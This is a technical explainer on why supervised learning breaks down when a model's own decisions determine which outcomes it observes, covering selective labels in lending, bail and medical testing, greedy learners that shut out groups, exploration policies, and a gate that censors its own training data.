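# Why supervised learning struggles when a model's predictions decide what data it sees next

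## How a model's predictions come to decide its data

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that builds a predictor from past cases with known outcomes. For example, a bank might have ten years of loan records, each listing what the bank knew about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. From these records, a program produces a rule that estimates how likely a new applicant is to repay. The mathematics behind the method assumes that the records don't depend on the rule. That assumption fails once the bank uses the rule to decide who gets a loan, because only people with loans can repay or default, and next year's rule learns from their records. The same loop occurs in laboratories that let a model pick the next molecule to test, in robots, in hospitals that ration diagnostic tests, and in many other uses of prediction.

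### What an average over independent examples is worth

Each record pairs an input $x$ (income, debts, years in the job) with an outcome $y$ (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted). A loss function puts a price on each mistake. Under squared loss, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the borrower repays and 0.81 if the borrower defaults. What the bank wants is a rule $f$ with low expected loss over the target distribution, meaning the population of cases on which the rule has to predict well. Nobody can compute that expectation without the whole population, so the learner minimises the average loss over the $n$ records it has:

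$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(f(x),y)\big] \qquad\text{gives way to}\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Fitting a model by minimising its average loss on the training data is called empirical risk minimisation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bases its account of the method on the identity $R(f)=\hat R(f)+[R(f)-\hat R(f)]$, where $R(f)$ is the true risk and $\hat R(f)$ is the training average. Fitting reduces the first term on the right but does nothing to limit the bracketed term, the generalisation gap, which is the amount by which the training average understates the true risk.

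If each record is drawn independently from the target distribution, the average loss of any one fixed rule settles near its expected loss as the number of records grows. But the learner picks the rule with the lowest average loss out of many, and a poor rule can do well by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. For $M$ candidate rules, $n$ records and losses between 0 and 1, the probability that any rule's expected loss is at least $\varepsilon$ above its training average is at most $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With a thousand rules, a thousand records and $\varepsilon = 0.08$, this is less than 0.3 percent. The bound holds for any distribution, even if none of the rules is correct, but it requires that the records be drawn independently and that new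 cases come from the same distribution.

Seldin describes what happens when either assumption fails. If the records depend on one another, the training average may approach the true risk more slowly than the bound implies, or never reach it. If new cases come from a different source, the average still converges, but not to the true risk on those cases. The loss in accuracy can be large. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with realistic mismatches between training and test cases, reports a classifier of land use in satellite images that scores 55.3 percent on the Americas and 32.8 percent on Africa. Geography caused that mismatch, whereas in the bank's loop the model itself causes it.

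### The loop as a product of probabilities

The loop begins when the bank fits a model to its records. The model predicts each new applicant's probability of repayment, and a decision rule turns that prediction into a choice, typically by approving everyone above a cutoff. Months later, the bank observes whether the approved borrowers repaid or defaulted, then refits the model on the enlarged set of records. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that there would be no such loop if new records were added regardless of the decision. Retraining causes harm because the bank's decisions determine which outcomes it records. A bank that somehow learned the outcome for every applicant, including those it turned away, could retrain nightly without this harm.

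Some vocabulary makes this exact. The history $h_{t-1}$ is everything observed before round $t$: the inputs or actions chosen, and the outcomes they returned. The acquisition policy $\pi_t$ is the rule that maps the history to what comes under observation next, and the probability it gives to a particular observation is that observation's propensity. When choices depend on earlier observations, the result is adaptively collected data. The probability of a whole dataset is then a product over rounds:

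$$P(\text{data})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\;\underbrace{\pi_t(x_t\mid h_{t-1})}_{\text{policy's choice given history}}\;\times\;\underbrace{p(y_t\mid x_t)}_{\text{outcome given input}}$$

Here $x_t$ stands for everything about the observation except its outcome. Often part of it comes from the world. In *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) write three factors per round: one for the case that arrives, one for the action the policy picks given the case and the history, and one for the outcome given the case and the action. This describes the contextual bandit, a repeated problem in which a learner sees a case, picks one action and observes only that action's reward.

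In textbook supervised learning, the first factor is the target distribution, which is the same in every round and does not depend on history. Replacing it with $\pi_t$ has three separate effects.

The training inputs shift with the policy, so the average training loss estimates the loss on the cases the policy favours. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) analyse this problem in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which items from a large unlabelled pool are worth labelling. The average loss over the chosen items is in general a biased estimate of the population risk, and labelling more items does not remove the bias if the chosen share of the pool stays constant.

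If the policy has zero probability of selecting a case in every round, that case's outcome never appears in the data, however much is collected. Positivity is the condition that every case that matters has a propensity above zero. Small propensities also cause problems, and they tend to get smaller. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) points out that popular algorithms push the propensities of certain actions towards zero as they learn, which makes the data more lopsided in later rounds.

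The examples also depend on one another, since $h_{t-1}$ contains the earlier outcomes. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) describes a learner that chooses between two options, starts at even odds, and raises the odds of an option that pays off. With a step size of one half, a single success on option one raises its chance of selection in the next round from 50 to 73 percent, so the success changes both the model and the data it will get. To find how the final model would have turned out without that success, one can rerun the later updates on the original data or let the altered learner collect new data. The two procedures give the same result for a fixed dataset but can give different results when the model's predictions affect its data. Rege constructs an example in which the same observation appears helpful under one procedure and harmful under the other.

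Bibaut and colleagues attribute the failure of the usual guarantees on bandit data to both the drift and the dependence. These guarantees normally hold for any class of rules, whether or not the class is correctly specified. A weaker kind of guarantee still largely holds on bandit data.

### What survives, and on what conditions

Suppose the bank works with a family of models $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$, and one member of the family is the truth. Maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ that makes the observed data most probable. Minimising average loss often amounts to the same thing, with squared error corresponding to bell-shaped noise of constant size and logarithmic loss to probabilities. Now put $p_\theta$ into the product formula. The policy factors contain no $\theta$. They do depend on the bank's earlier estimates of $\theta$, but those are functions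 of the history, which by the time of the analysis is a fixed record. As a function of $\theta$, then,

$$L(\theta)\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x_t),$$

and this is what one would write down for independent data. The bank can refit with ordinary software and needn't even know what its policy was. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) makes the same cancellation for decision processes with hidden states. The policy there is fixed in advance, though the algebra asks only that the unknown parameter be absent from the policy's factor.

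In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) restate and clarify a result on missing data that Donald Rubin published in 1976. For likelihood and Bayesian inference, an analyst may ignore the process that hides some of the data if two conditions hold. The probability of the gaps that occurred must not depend on the values inside the gaps, and the parameters of the hiding process must be distinct from those of the model. An acquisition policy that runs on recorded history meets both conditions, so its data collection is ignorable. It cannot respond to outcomes that nobody has observed, and its settings carry no private information about $\theta$. Collection becomes non-ignorable if a loan officer rejects applicants on a hunch and leaves the hunch out of the file.

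Even when selection is ignorable for the likelihood, it can change how an estimate behaves across repeated samples. Suppose a lender tries out a new group of applicants, all with the same unknown repayment rate $\theta$. The lender makes one loan, and makes a second only if the first is repaid. The possible records are two repayments, with probability $\theta^2$; a repayment and then a default, with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$; or a single default, with probability $1-\theta$. A lender who had fixed the number of loans beforehand would write the same expressions, so the stopping rule doesn't change the likelihood, and the maximum-likelihood estimates are 1, ½ and 0. But if $\theta$ is 0.8, those estimates average $0.64\times 1+0.16\times\tfrac12+0.2\times 0=0.72$ over many such lenders, while lenders who always made two loans would average 0.8. Standard errors and confidence intervals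 describe how an estimate behaves across repetitions, so the stopping rule matters for them. Seaman and colleagues show that one can safely compute this behaviour as if the pattern of missing data were fixed when the probability of that pattern does not depend on the data, a condition that a policy designed to react to outcomes does not meet.

Coverage is the next worry. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study training inputs that differ from the target inputs while the relation of outcome to input stays the same. They prove that if the model family contains the truth, plain maximum likelihood on the training data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Its excess loss on the target shrinks like

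$$\frac{\text{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how sharply training inputs and target inputs pin down the parameters. For a straight line through the origin with constant noise, the trace is just a ratio of mean squared inputs. If target inputs lie three times as far from zero as training inputs, the learner needs nine times as many examples for the same error. Drift costs data here, and given enough data the answer still comes out right. Strict positivity isn't needed either, because a correct formula extrapolates. What the learner cannot do without is variation: if the policy never varies some feature that matters, $\mathcal I_S$ has no inverse and the bound is void. The theorem assumes independent draws from the training distribution, so it deals with drift and leaves the dependence between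 rounds aside.

It also depends heavily on the model family being right. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ and the learner fits straight lines. The best line is $x-\tfrac16$ for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $2x-\tfrac23$ for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2. At $x=2$, where the truth is 4, these lines predict 1.8 and 3.3. Each line is the best fit over its own inputs, so when the family is wrong, the policy that chooses the inputs also determines which line is learned. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) states the general fact that uncorrected maximum likelihood finds the model closest to the truth on the training distribution, which can be far from the best model for the target.

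Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that their families nearly contain the true function. Farquhar and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that correcting the bias of active learning helped linear regression but could be useless or even harmful when training neural networks. Still, a family rich enough to contain the true function also contains many functions that match it at every collected point and differ from it elsewhere. For a very flexible model, much of the problem of having the wrong family is therefore probably replaced by the problem of poor data coverage.

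Unrecorded influences are the hardest of these problems to detect from the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives bail and lending as examples. Judges act on information missing from the file, and loan applicants accept or refuse terms for private reasons. In medicine, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), patient characteristics, clinician judgment and available resources all affect who gets a diagnostic test. If a judge releases the defendants who seem steady in court, then among defendants with identical files, the released ones will be safer. The observed outcomes therefore follow $p(y\mid x,\text{released})$ rather than $p(y\mid x)$, and more data of the same kind makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. When the decision-maker sees more than the record contains, *Identification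 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows the answer to a range, for particular loss functions. To get a single answer, it assumes that selection was random given the record and that every kind of case had a real chance of being selected and of not being selected. A fully automated policy has an advantage here because everything it acted on is on record, provided the logs are kept.

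### Four forms of the loop

In lending, the policy decides which outcomes are observed. Applicants come on their own, and the bank records the features of all of them, but it sees repayment only for those it accepts. This one-sided feedback distorts testing as much as training. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes, a bank that checks a predictor against its own files measures the error among accepted applicants, $\mathbb{E}[(y-f(x))^2\mid\text{accepted}]$. That measure excludes applicants the bank wrongly rejected.

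In laboratory work, the policy more often selects the inputs themselves. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) describes a set-up in which a small model predicts the fitness of protein variants that differ from the original by one amino acid. Each round, a rule picks 96 unmeasured variants, their measured values are returned, and the model retrains on all the measurements so far. A language model may propose changes to the training recipe and to the picking rule. The program reverts a recipe change if it fails to improve the cross-validated score, but it never reverts a change to the picking rule, because measurements can't be un-ordered. The score is also computed from these measurements, so the picking rule affects both the score and the training set. Because measured fitness guides the choice of the next batch, the training data themselves cause the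 shift in inputs, which is called feedback covariate shift.

A policy can also influence its inputs without choosing them, because its actions affect the situations it faces later. In Seldin's example of medical treatment, treating one patient doesn't affect the next patient's condition, so a series of different patients fits the bandit model. The model no longer fits when a doctor treats the same patient repeatedly, because each treatment changes the patient's state at the next one. The product formula then includes a separate factor for the arriving case, $p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, where $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action. Similarly, a robot that drifts off its path has to act from wherever it ends up.

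The remaining form occurs within a single case. A doctor orders a blood test, then uses the result to decide whether a scan is worthwhile. The aim is a better answer about this patient, and the history starts afresh with the next one. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) describes an equivalent for scientific experiments, in which a neural network trained beforehand on simulated histories takes the designs and results so far and returns the next experiment to run. This loop can finish without the model changing, whereas in the other forms each round of data shapes the next version of the model.

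### Two neighbouring problems

The discussion so far assumes that the same input has the same distribution of outcomes whatever the model predicts. Research on performative prediction covers cases where this assumption fails because people, or whole populations, change in response to predictions. Seldin mentions forecasts of congestion on a network link, which become wrong once operators reroute traffic in response. Pagan and colleagues describe a lending case in which a high predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, distinguish performative prediction, where the population reacts to the model, from active learning and bandits, which alter the sample. The term "feedback loop" can refer to either effect, and *When Predictions Shape Reality*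 (2026) lists both under it. They can also occur together. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker publishes a model, the population shifts in response, and outcomes are then observed only for the people accepted. That paper also notes that hidden outcomes can hurt performance even when the population doesn't change, which is reason enough to treat the two effects separately.

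Training on a model's own output is a different case, because the model supplies the labels. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) describe an image-tagging model whose users post its tags online, where developers collect them to train the next version. Each round adds $m$ examples labeled by humans and $k$ labeled by the latest model. The images always come from the same distribution and every image has a label, but the model's mistakes are treated as ground truth in later training. Taori and Hashimoto show that if each round of training adds at most $\delta$ to the bias already in the data, the total amplification stays below $\delta(m+k)/m$, which is $2\delta$ when human and machine labels arrive in equal numbers. Generated text can still be part of an acquisition loop. Rege counts the later training stages of language models as a leading case, since the current version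 of the model determines the data that come next. Such on-policy data, gathered by running the model being trained, fit the product formula as long as something other than the model scores the text, because the text is then the policy's choice and the score is the outcome.

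## When outcomes are seen only for the cases a model accepts

A lender that sees repayment only on the loans it grants can discover that its model rates a group of applicants too highly, but not that it rates them too low. If the rating is too high, the lender grants the loans, some borrowers default, and the next fit lowers the rating. If the rating is too low, the lender turns the applicants away and never learns that they would have repaid, so refitting the model may never correct the mistake.

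### More than class imbalance

Because lenders accept the applicants who look safe, defaults are rarer in their records than among all applicants. Standard treatments for this class imbalance include counting each default several times during training. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) shows that one-sided feedback does harm beyond imbalance, which is commonly believed to be its main harm. Suppose a bank rejects every self-employed applicant. Tripling the weight of each default changes the bank's estimates for salaried borrowers, but it has no self-employed records to reweight.

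Their measure of harm, the one-sided loss, compares each decision with the one that a fully informed lender would make. Let $\mu(x)$ be the expected value of an applicant with features $x$, and $c$ the cutoff at which accepting just pays. The loss on that applicant is

$$r(x)=\begin{cases}|\mu(x)-c| & \text{if the decision is wrong,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is right.}\end{cases}$$

In the hiring example, $c$ is the cost of employing someone and $\mu(x)$ is the revenue the person is expected to bring in. If employing someone costs 40,000, turning away a candidate worth 50,000 loses 10,000, and hiring one worth 39,000 loses 1,000. The one-sided loss, added up over all applicants, is the learner's regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice.

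### How a greedy learner shuts out a good group

A greedy learner refits on the outcomes observed so far and always takes the choice that its current fit ranks best. In lending, it accepts every applicant whose predicted value meets the cutoff. Jiang and colleagues prove that such a learner can keep losing money at a constant rate forever, even when it fits the correct formula and starts with a random sample of labelled cases.

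Their construction has one group that makes up 10 percent of applicants and shares no features with the rest, so other people's outcomes reveal nothing about it. Say the group's true value is 0.1 above the cutoff, individual outcomes vary around that value with variance 1, and the initial sample contains 25 members of the group. The learner's estimate for the group is then the average of 25 outcomes, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$. The truth lies half a standard error above the cutoff, so the estimate falls below the cutoff with probability

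$$\Phi(-0.5)\approx 0.31,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In that event, the learner rejects the group's next applicant, gets no label, keeps the same estimate and rejects the one after. Out of every 10,000 later applicants, about 1,000 belong to the group, and rejecting them costs 0.1 each, or 100 in total. The next 10,000 applicants cost another 100.

The 31 percent covers only groups whose estimates start below the cutoff. A group that starts above it gets more labels, but a run of bad outcomes can still pull its estimate below the cutoff, and then the labels stop. If the learner refits after every outcome, these later exclusions raise the total risk of exclusion to nearly 60 percent. But a group whose true value is 0.1 below the cutoff can't stay accepted indefinitely, because each acceptance adds a label and the average eventually approaches the true value.

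The theorem covers any group whose margin over the cutoff, $\tau$, is at most $1/\sqrt{n'}$, where $n'$ is the number of its members in the initial sample. Jiang and colleagues show that the chance of exclusion is at least one tenth, and the expected loss then grows in proportion to $\tau$ times the number of remaining rounds. With 400 initial labels from the group instead of 25, the chance of starting below the cutoff drops to 2.3 percent. The assumption that groups share no features is extreme, since real groups overlap in income, age and much else. In general, whether a greedy learner gets stuck depends on how much the accepted cases reveal about the rejected ones.

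### What it costs to avoid the trap

One solution is to accept everyone for a trial period, fit a model on the complete outcomes, and use it unchanged from then on. Jiang and colleagues call this a passive learner. With $T$ applicants, the best length for the trial period is of order $T^{2/3}$, and the total loss is of the same order. The average loss per applicant is then about $T^{-1/3}$, so reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ applicants. Their adaptive learner refits throughout and accepts an applicant if the prediction plus an allowance for its uncertainty clears the cutoff. Its total loss grows like $\sqrt T$, so about $1/\varepsilon^2$ applicants suffice. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the passive learner needs a million applicants and the adaptive one needs ten thousand. Both rates are upper bounds. The passive bound assumes that applicants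 come independently from a fixed population, while the adaptive bound holds for any sequence of applicants.

The 2020 experiments replayed ten public datasets with the labels of rejected cases hidden. The datasets included Adult (48,842 census records, with high income as the outcome), Bank (45,211 marketing contacts, with a purchase as the outcome) and German (1,000 credit files). Each run fitted a first model to 5 percent of the data, then presented the rest in sequence. The table gives the total one-sided loss, averaged over ten random splits, with the cutoff set so that 50 or 70 percent of cases fall below it.

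| Dataset and cutoff | Linear, greedy | Linear, adaptive | Logistic, greedy | Logistic, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 50% | 239.45 | 144.92 | 43.48 | 42.63 |
| Adult, 70% | 134.74 | 129.81 | 102.86 | 100.06 |
| Bank, 50% | 164.23 | 74.64 | 23.22 | 23.23 |
| Bank, 70% | 207.60 | 137.24 | 85.72 | 85.75 |
| German, 50% | 14.70 | 9.63 | 35.71 | 20.33 |
| German, 70% | 15.89 | 13.07 | 42.55 | 37.12 |

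With linear regression, the adaptive learner cut the loss by 40 percent on Adult and by more than half on Bank at the lower cutoff. With logistic regression, it reduced it by about 2 percent on Adult and not at all on Bank. The gains were probably larger with linear regression because a straight line is the wrong formula for a yes-or-no outcome, so the fitted line depends on which cases the learner accepts. The experiments treated the fit to the whole dataset as the truth, so any departure from that line would count as loss. On German, which has only 50 initial labels, the adaptive learner helped with both models, which is consistent with the theorem.

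Two further details weaken the case for the adaptive learner. Jiang and colleagues tuned every method except the greedy one for its best result on each dataset, which a lender can't do because it meets each applicant only once. And when only the top 5 percent of Adult cases deserved acceptance, adding random noise to the linear predictions did better, with a loss of 131 against 153 for the adaptive learner and 179 for the greedy one. The greedy learner isn't always the worst choice either. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of email spam filtering in which it did better than turning some rejections into acceptances at random, the method recommended in apple tasting, the earliest theory of one-sided feedback.

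### When the decision-maker saw more than the file

In the cases so far, the learner made the decisions using only recorded features, but the available outcomes often come from years of human decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this problem its usual name and used bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them, and the judge may have noticed things that aren't in the file. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in testing AI systems for medicine and finance.

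When outcomes are seen only for released defendants, the standard correction is to weight each of them by the inverse of the probability of release given the file. This fails if the judge also relies on something the file doesn't record. In a hypothetical group of defendants with identical files, half seem steady in court. If everyone were released, 10 percent of the steady defendants and 40 percent of the others would reoffend, so the true rate is 25 percent. The judge releases 80 percent of the steady defendants and 30 percent of the others. Of all defendants, 55 percent are released and 10 percent are released and reoffend, so the rate among those released is about 18 percent. Because the files are identical, every released defendant gets the same weight, and the corrected estimate is still 18 percent.

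*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker used. One obstacle is a lack of positivity. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to give extra weight to. The paper proposes labeling cases that decision-makers consistently reject as bad outcomes and training on them. This works if the consistency reflects expertise, but if it reflects a shared prejudice, the training labels will contain that prejudice.

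In medical records, missing labels are often filled in by default. Suppose a disease affects 10 percent of patients in each of two groups, and doctors test 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, choosing at random within each. If the database counts untested patients as healthy, the disease appears in 8 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second. Researchers call this source of bias disparate censorship. A model trained on that database gives the less-tested group lower risk scores, and a hospital that rations tests by risk score will then test that group even less.

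### Learning from judges who disagree

One judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. If courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, the judges' caseloads are comparable, and the lenient judges' records include outcomes for some of the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detain. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a stricter one releases 70. The analyst ranks the lenient judge's 90 by a model's risk score and removes the 20 riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are known, so the analyst can compare their failure rate with that of the stricter judge's 70. The outcomes of the ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained remain unknown.

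Contraction evaluates a model that already exists. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use differences between judges to train one. They treat the assignment of the judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. For two judges, A and B, and defendants with identical files, their estimate of the reoffending rate reduces to

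$$\frac{P(\text{released and reoffends}\mid A)-P(\text{released and reoffends}\mid B)}{P(\text{released}\mid A)-P(\text{released}\mid B)}.$$

Suppose B is the judge from the bail example, who releases 55 percent of defendants, and 10 percent of all B's defendants are released and reoffend. Suppose A's release rate is 15 percentage points higher for each group, at 95 percent of the steady defendants and 45 percent of the others. A releases 70 percent overall, and 13.75 percent of all A's defendants are released and reoffend. The formula gives $3.75/15=25$ percent, which is the true rate.

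The result depends on which defendants A is lenient towards. If A releases 80 percent of steady defendants, as B does, but 60 percent of unsteady ones, A's overall release rate is still 70 percent. Then 16 percent of A's defendants go free and reoffend, and the formula gives $6/15=40$ percent, which is the rate for unsteady defendants alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right exactly when the unrecorded traits that make judges differ are uncorrelated with the outcome, and they consider this condition too strong for most uses. Without it, the data still limit the true rate to a range. In the version where A is equally lenient towards everyone, 13.75 percent of A's defendants are known to reoffend and 30 percent are detained, so their outcomes are unknown. The true rate therefore lies between 13.75 and 43.75 percent. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest such bounds and train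 a classifier to do well in the worst case within them.

Many lenders have no set of comparable officers with randomly assigned cases. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-Sided Feedback*, rely instead on a shadow variable. This is a recorded feature that is related to the outcome but has no further bearing on the decision once the outcome and the other features are fixed. Suppose loan officers approve a share $g$ of the applicants who would repay and a share $b$ of those who would default, whatever the applicant's number of social contacts. Among applicants with few contacts, 40 percent get a loan and repay, and 20 percent get a loan and default. Among those with many contacts, the figures are 60 and 10 percent. Dividing by the approval rates recovers everyone who would repay and everyone who would default, and together these must make up each whole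 group:

$$\frac{0.40}{g}+\frac{0.20}{b}=1,\qquad \frac{0.60}{g}+\frac{0.10}{b}=1.$$

The solution is $g=0.8$ and $b=0.4$, so half of the applicants with few contacts would repay, although two thirds of the approved ones did. If contacts had no relation to repayment, the two equations would be the same and would have no unique solution.

In one simulation by Chu and colleagues, where the true value of a decision rule was known, a standard estimator that assumes the file is complete was off by 0.41 on average with 1,000 cases and by 0.35 with 2,000. The shadow-variable estimator was off by 0.05 and 0.03. They also applied the method to 42,777 customers of a financial technology company, using the number of social connections as the shadow variable, and it produced better lending rules than three alternatives. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because they scored all the rules with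 their own estimator. They also tested whether social connections qualified as a shadow variable and found no significant evidence against it, but such a test can miss a violation.

### How long to keep paying for outcomes

A lender that is still making decisions can buy the missing outcomes by granting loans that its model advises against. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how long this is worth doing in the simplest case, where all applicants look alike and share one unknown repayment rate. A repaid loan earns $1-c$, a default costs $c$, and a rejection earns nothing. Each later applicant counts slightly less than the one before, by a discount factor $\gamma$. After $n$ outcomes with an estimated repayment rate $\hat p$, the value of the best policy is

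$$V(n,\hat p)=\max\Big\{\hat p-c+\gamma\big[\hat p\,V_{\text{repaid}}+(1-\hat p)\,V_{\text{defaulted}}\big],\;0\Big\},$$

where $V_{\text{repaid}}$ and $V_{\text{defaulted}}$ are the values after one more outcome of each kind. The zero is what the lender gets by stopping.

Suppose lending pays when the repayment rate exceeds $c=0.7$, and two of the first three borrowers have repaid. The estimated repayment rate is 0.667, so one more loan has an expected loss of 0.033. But if that borrower repays, the estimate rises to 0.75, and lending to everyone from then on is worth 0.05 per loan, or 5 in total with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$. Making the loan, and stopping if the borrower defaults, is therefore worth about $-0.033+0.99\times\tfrac23\times 5\approx 3.3$. Now suppose 200 of the first 300 borrowers have repaid. The estimate is again 0.667, but it would take 34 repayments in a row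 to raise it to 0.7, so one more loan has far less value as a test.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, proves that, in general, the lowest estimate at which the lender should accept an applicant starts below $c$ and rises towards it as labels accumulate. Wei extends the policy to several types of applicant by running a separate copy for each type.

This optimal policy can still shut out a creditworthy group for good after an unlucky start, because once the lender stops accepting applicants, its estimate never changes. The lender stops because it expects further tests to cost more than they return. If the lender instead maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, with no discounting, Wei shows that it should keep accepting applicants with some positive probability, whatever it currently believes. The best amount of exploration therefore depends on how much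 weight the lender gives to the distant future. Neither calculation includes the excluded applicants' losses unless someone adds them to the reward.

Lending far below the cutoff can be very expensive, so *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) sets a floor on the credit scores a lender will accept. The lender accepts everyone above the cutoff $\theta$, accepts people between the floor and $\theta$ with a small probability, and rejects everyone below the floor. It sets the floor using a reference point in the estimated distribution of unqualified applicants' scores, so that, under the current estimate, half of the unqualified people between the floor and $\theta$ score below the reference point. If more than half of the unqualified people it accepts from that range score below the reference point, the estimate was too high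 and the lender lowers it.

For example, suppose the lender believes that unqualified applicants' scores follow a bell curve with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, and the cutoff is 8.5. If the reference point is the median, the floor is 5.5. Moving the reference point to the 60th percentile raises the floor to about 6.4, so the lender explores less far below the cutoff.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth for single-peaked distributions, whereas a lender that never explores permanently overestimates the scores. In their simulations, deeper exploration led to fewer wrong decisions but did worse when they weighted each error by its distance from the cutoff. They also analyse cheaper tests, such as a very small loan, which an unqualified borrower may manage to repay. These tests produce less reliable labels and correct the estimates more slowly, but they can lower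 the total cost.

Nobody below the floor gets a loan, so the lender's beliefs about those people depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. The main proofs require a single score with one unknown parameter. Data can also be scarce above the floor. In the Adult experiment, only 1,080 high earners were non-white, and the estimate for that group had not reached the true value when the data ran out.

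### A gate that censors its own training data

The same structure now occurs in AI systems that use a cheap model to decide when an expensive one should run. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, analyse this design. The cheap predictor scores each candidate task, a gate passes on those above a threshold, and the expensive model carries them out. The predictor then retrains on the results. If $e(i)$ is the probability that the gate lets candidate $i$ through, the predictor trains on

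$$p_{\text{train}}(i)\;\propto\;p_{\text{candidates}}(i)\,e(i),$$

so candidates below the threshold never appear in its training data.

One of their applications is training language models on problems with automatically checked answers. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times and learns by comparing its successes with its failures, so it learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails. With eight attempts and a success probability of $p$, the chance of a mixed result is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. That is 8 percent for a problem with $p=0.01$, and skipping it saves computation. If the model later improves to $p=0.3$ on that problem, the chance rises to 94 percent, but the gate may keep skipping it because the predictor gets no new results for it.

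The gate acts only on a recorded score, so the skipped results are missing at random in Rubin's sense, although Wang and colleagues describe them as missing not at random. This makes the gate easier to repair than the bail records. The damage comes from propensities of zero, because candidates below the threshold have no chance of being run. Choosing more randomly among the candidates above the threshold doesn't change that. The system has to run some candidates from the whole pool, or audit a fixed share of the rejected ones regardless of their scores. Every propensity is then known, and the results can be reweighted to give an unbiased estimate of the predictor's error.

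Audits reduce the computation saved. If one candidate in ten is worth running, a perfect gate cuts computation tenfold. Auditing 5 percent of the rejected candidates means running 14.5 percent of the pool instead of 10 percent, which lowers the reduction to about sevenfold. Wang and colleagues leave open how low the audit rate can go when the computationally intensive model and the supply of candidates both keep changing, and they rank this first among the problems in their framework that need theory.

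## When a learner that never explores gets stuck for good

A greedy lender can stay wrong forever about a group it rejects, because rejections produce no data. In many other decisions, the outcome of one choice also gives information about the others. A greedy learner then recovers from a mistaken choice if repeating it would eventually reveal the mistake.

### Linear and sublinear regret

The simplest setting for this question is the multi-armed bandit problem. In each round, a learner picks one of $K$ options and observes a noisy reward for that option only. Each option has a fixed mean reward, and there are no applicant or patient features that change between rounds. If the best option is worth 0.6 on average and the learner always picks one worth 0.5, its regret is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000. This regret is linear because the average loss per round never shrinks. If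 the learner instead makes the same mistake 100 times and then always picks the best option, its regret stays at 10 however long it runs. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round approaches zero.

A greedy learner can have linear regret after a single unlucky trial. Suppose two unrelated options pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise pay 0. The learner tries each once, then always picks the option with the higher average. With probability $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, the better option pays 0 and the worse one pays 1. The worse option's average then always stays above 0, while the better option's stays at 0, so the learner never tries the better option again. This case alone adds $0.2\times0.1=0.02$ per round to the expected regret. Expected regret averages over all possible runs, so it can be linear even if most runs go well.

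### Wrong beliefs that the data confirm

A learner often has some information about how the rewards of different options are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) represents this information as a finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. The greedy learner starts with some trial data. In each round, it finds the listed function with the smallest squared error on all the data so far and picks the option with the highest reward under that function.

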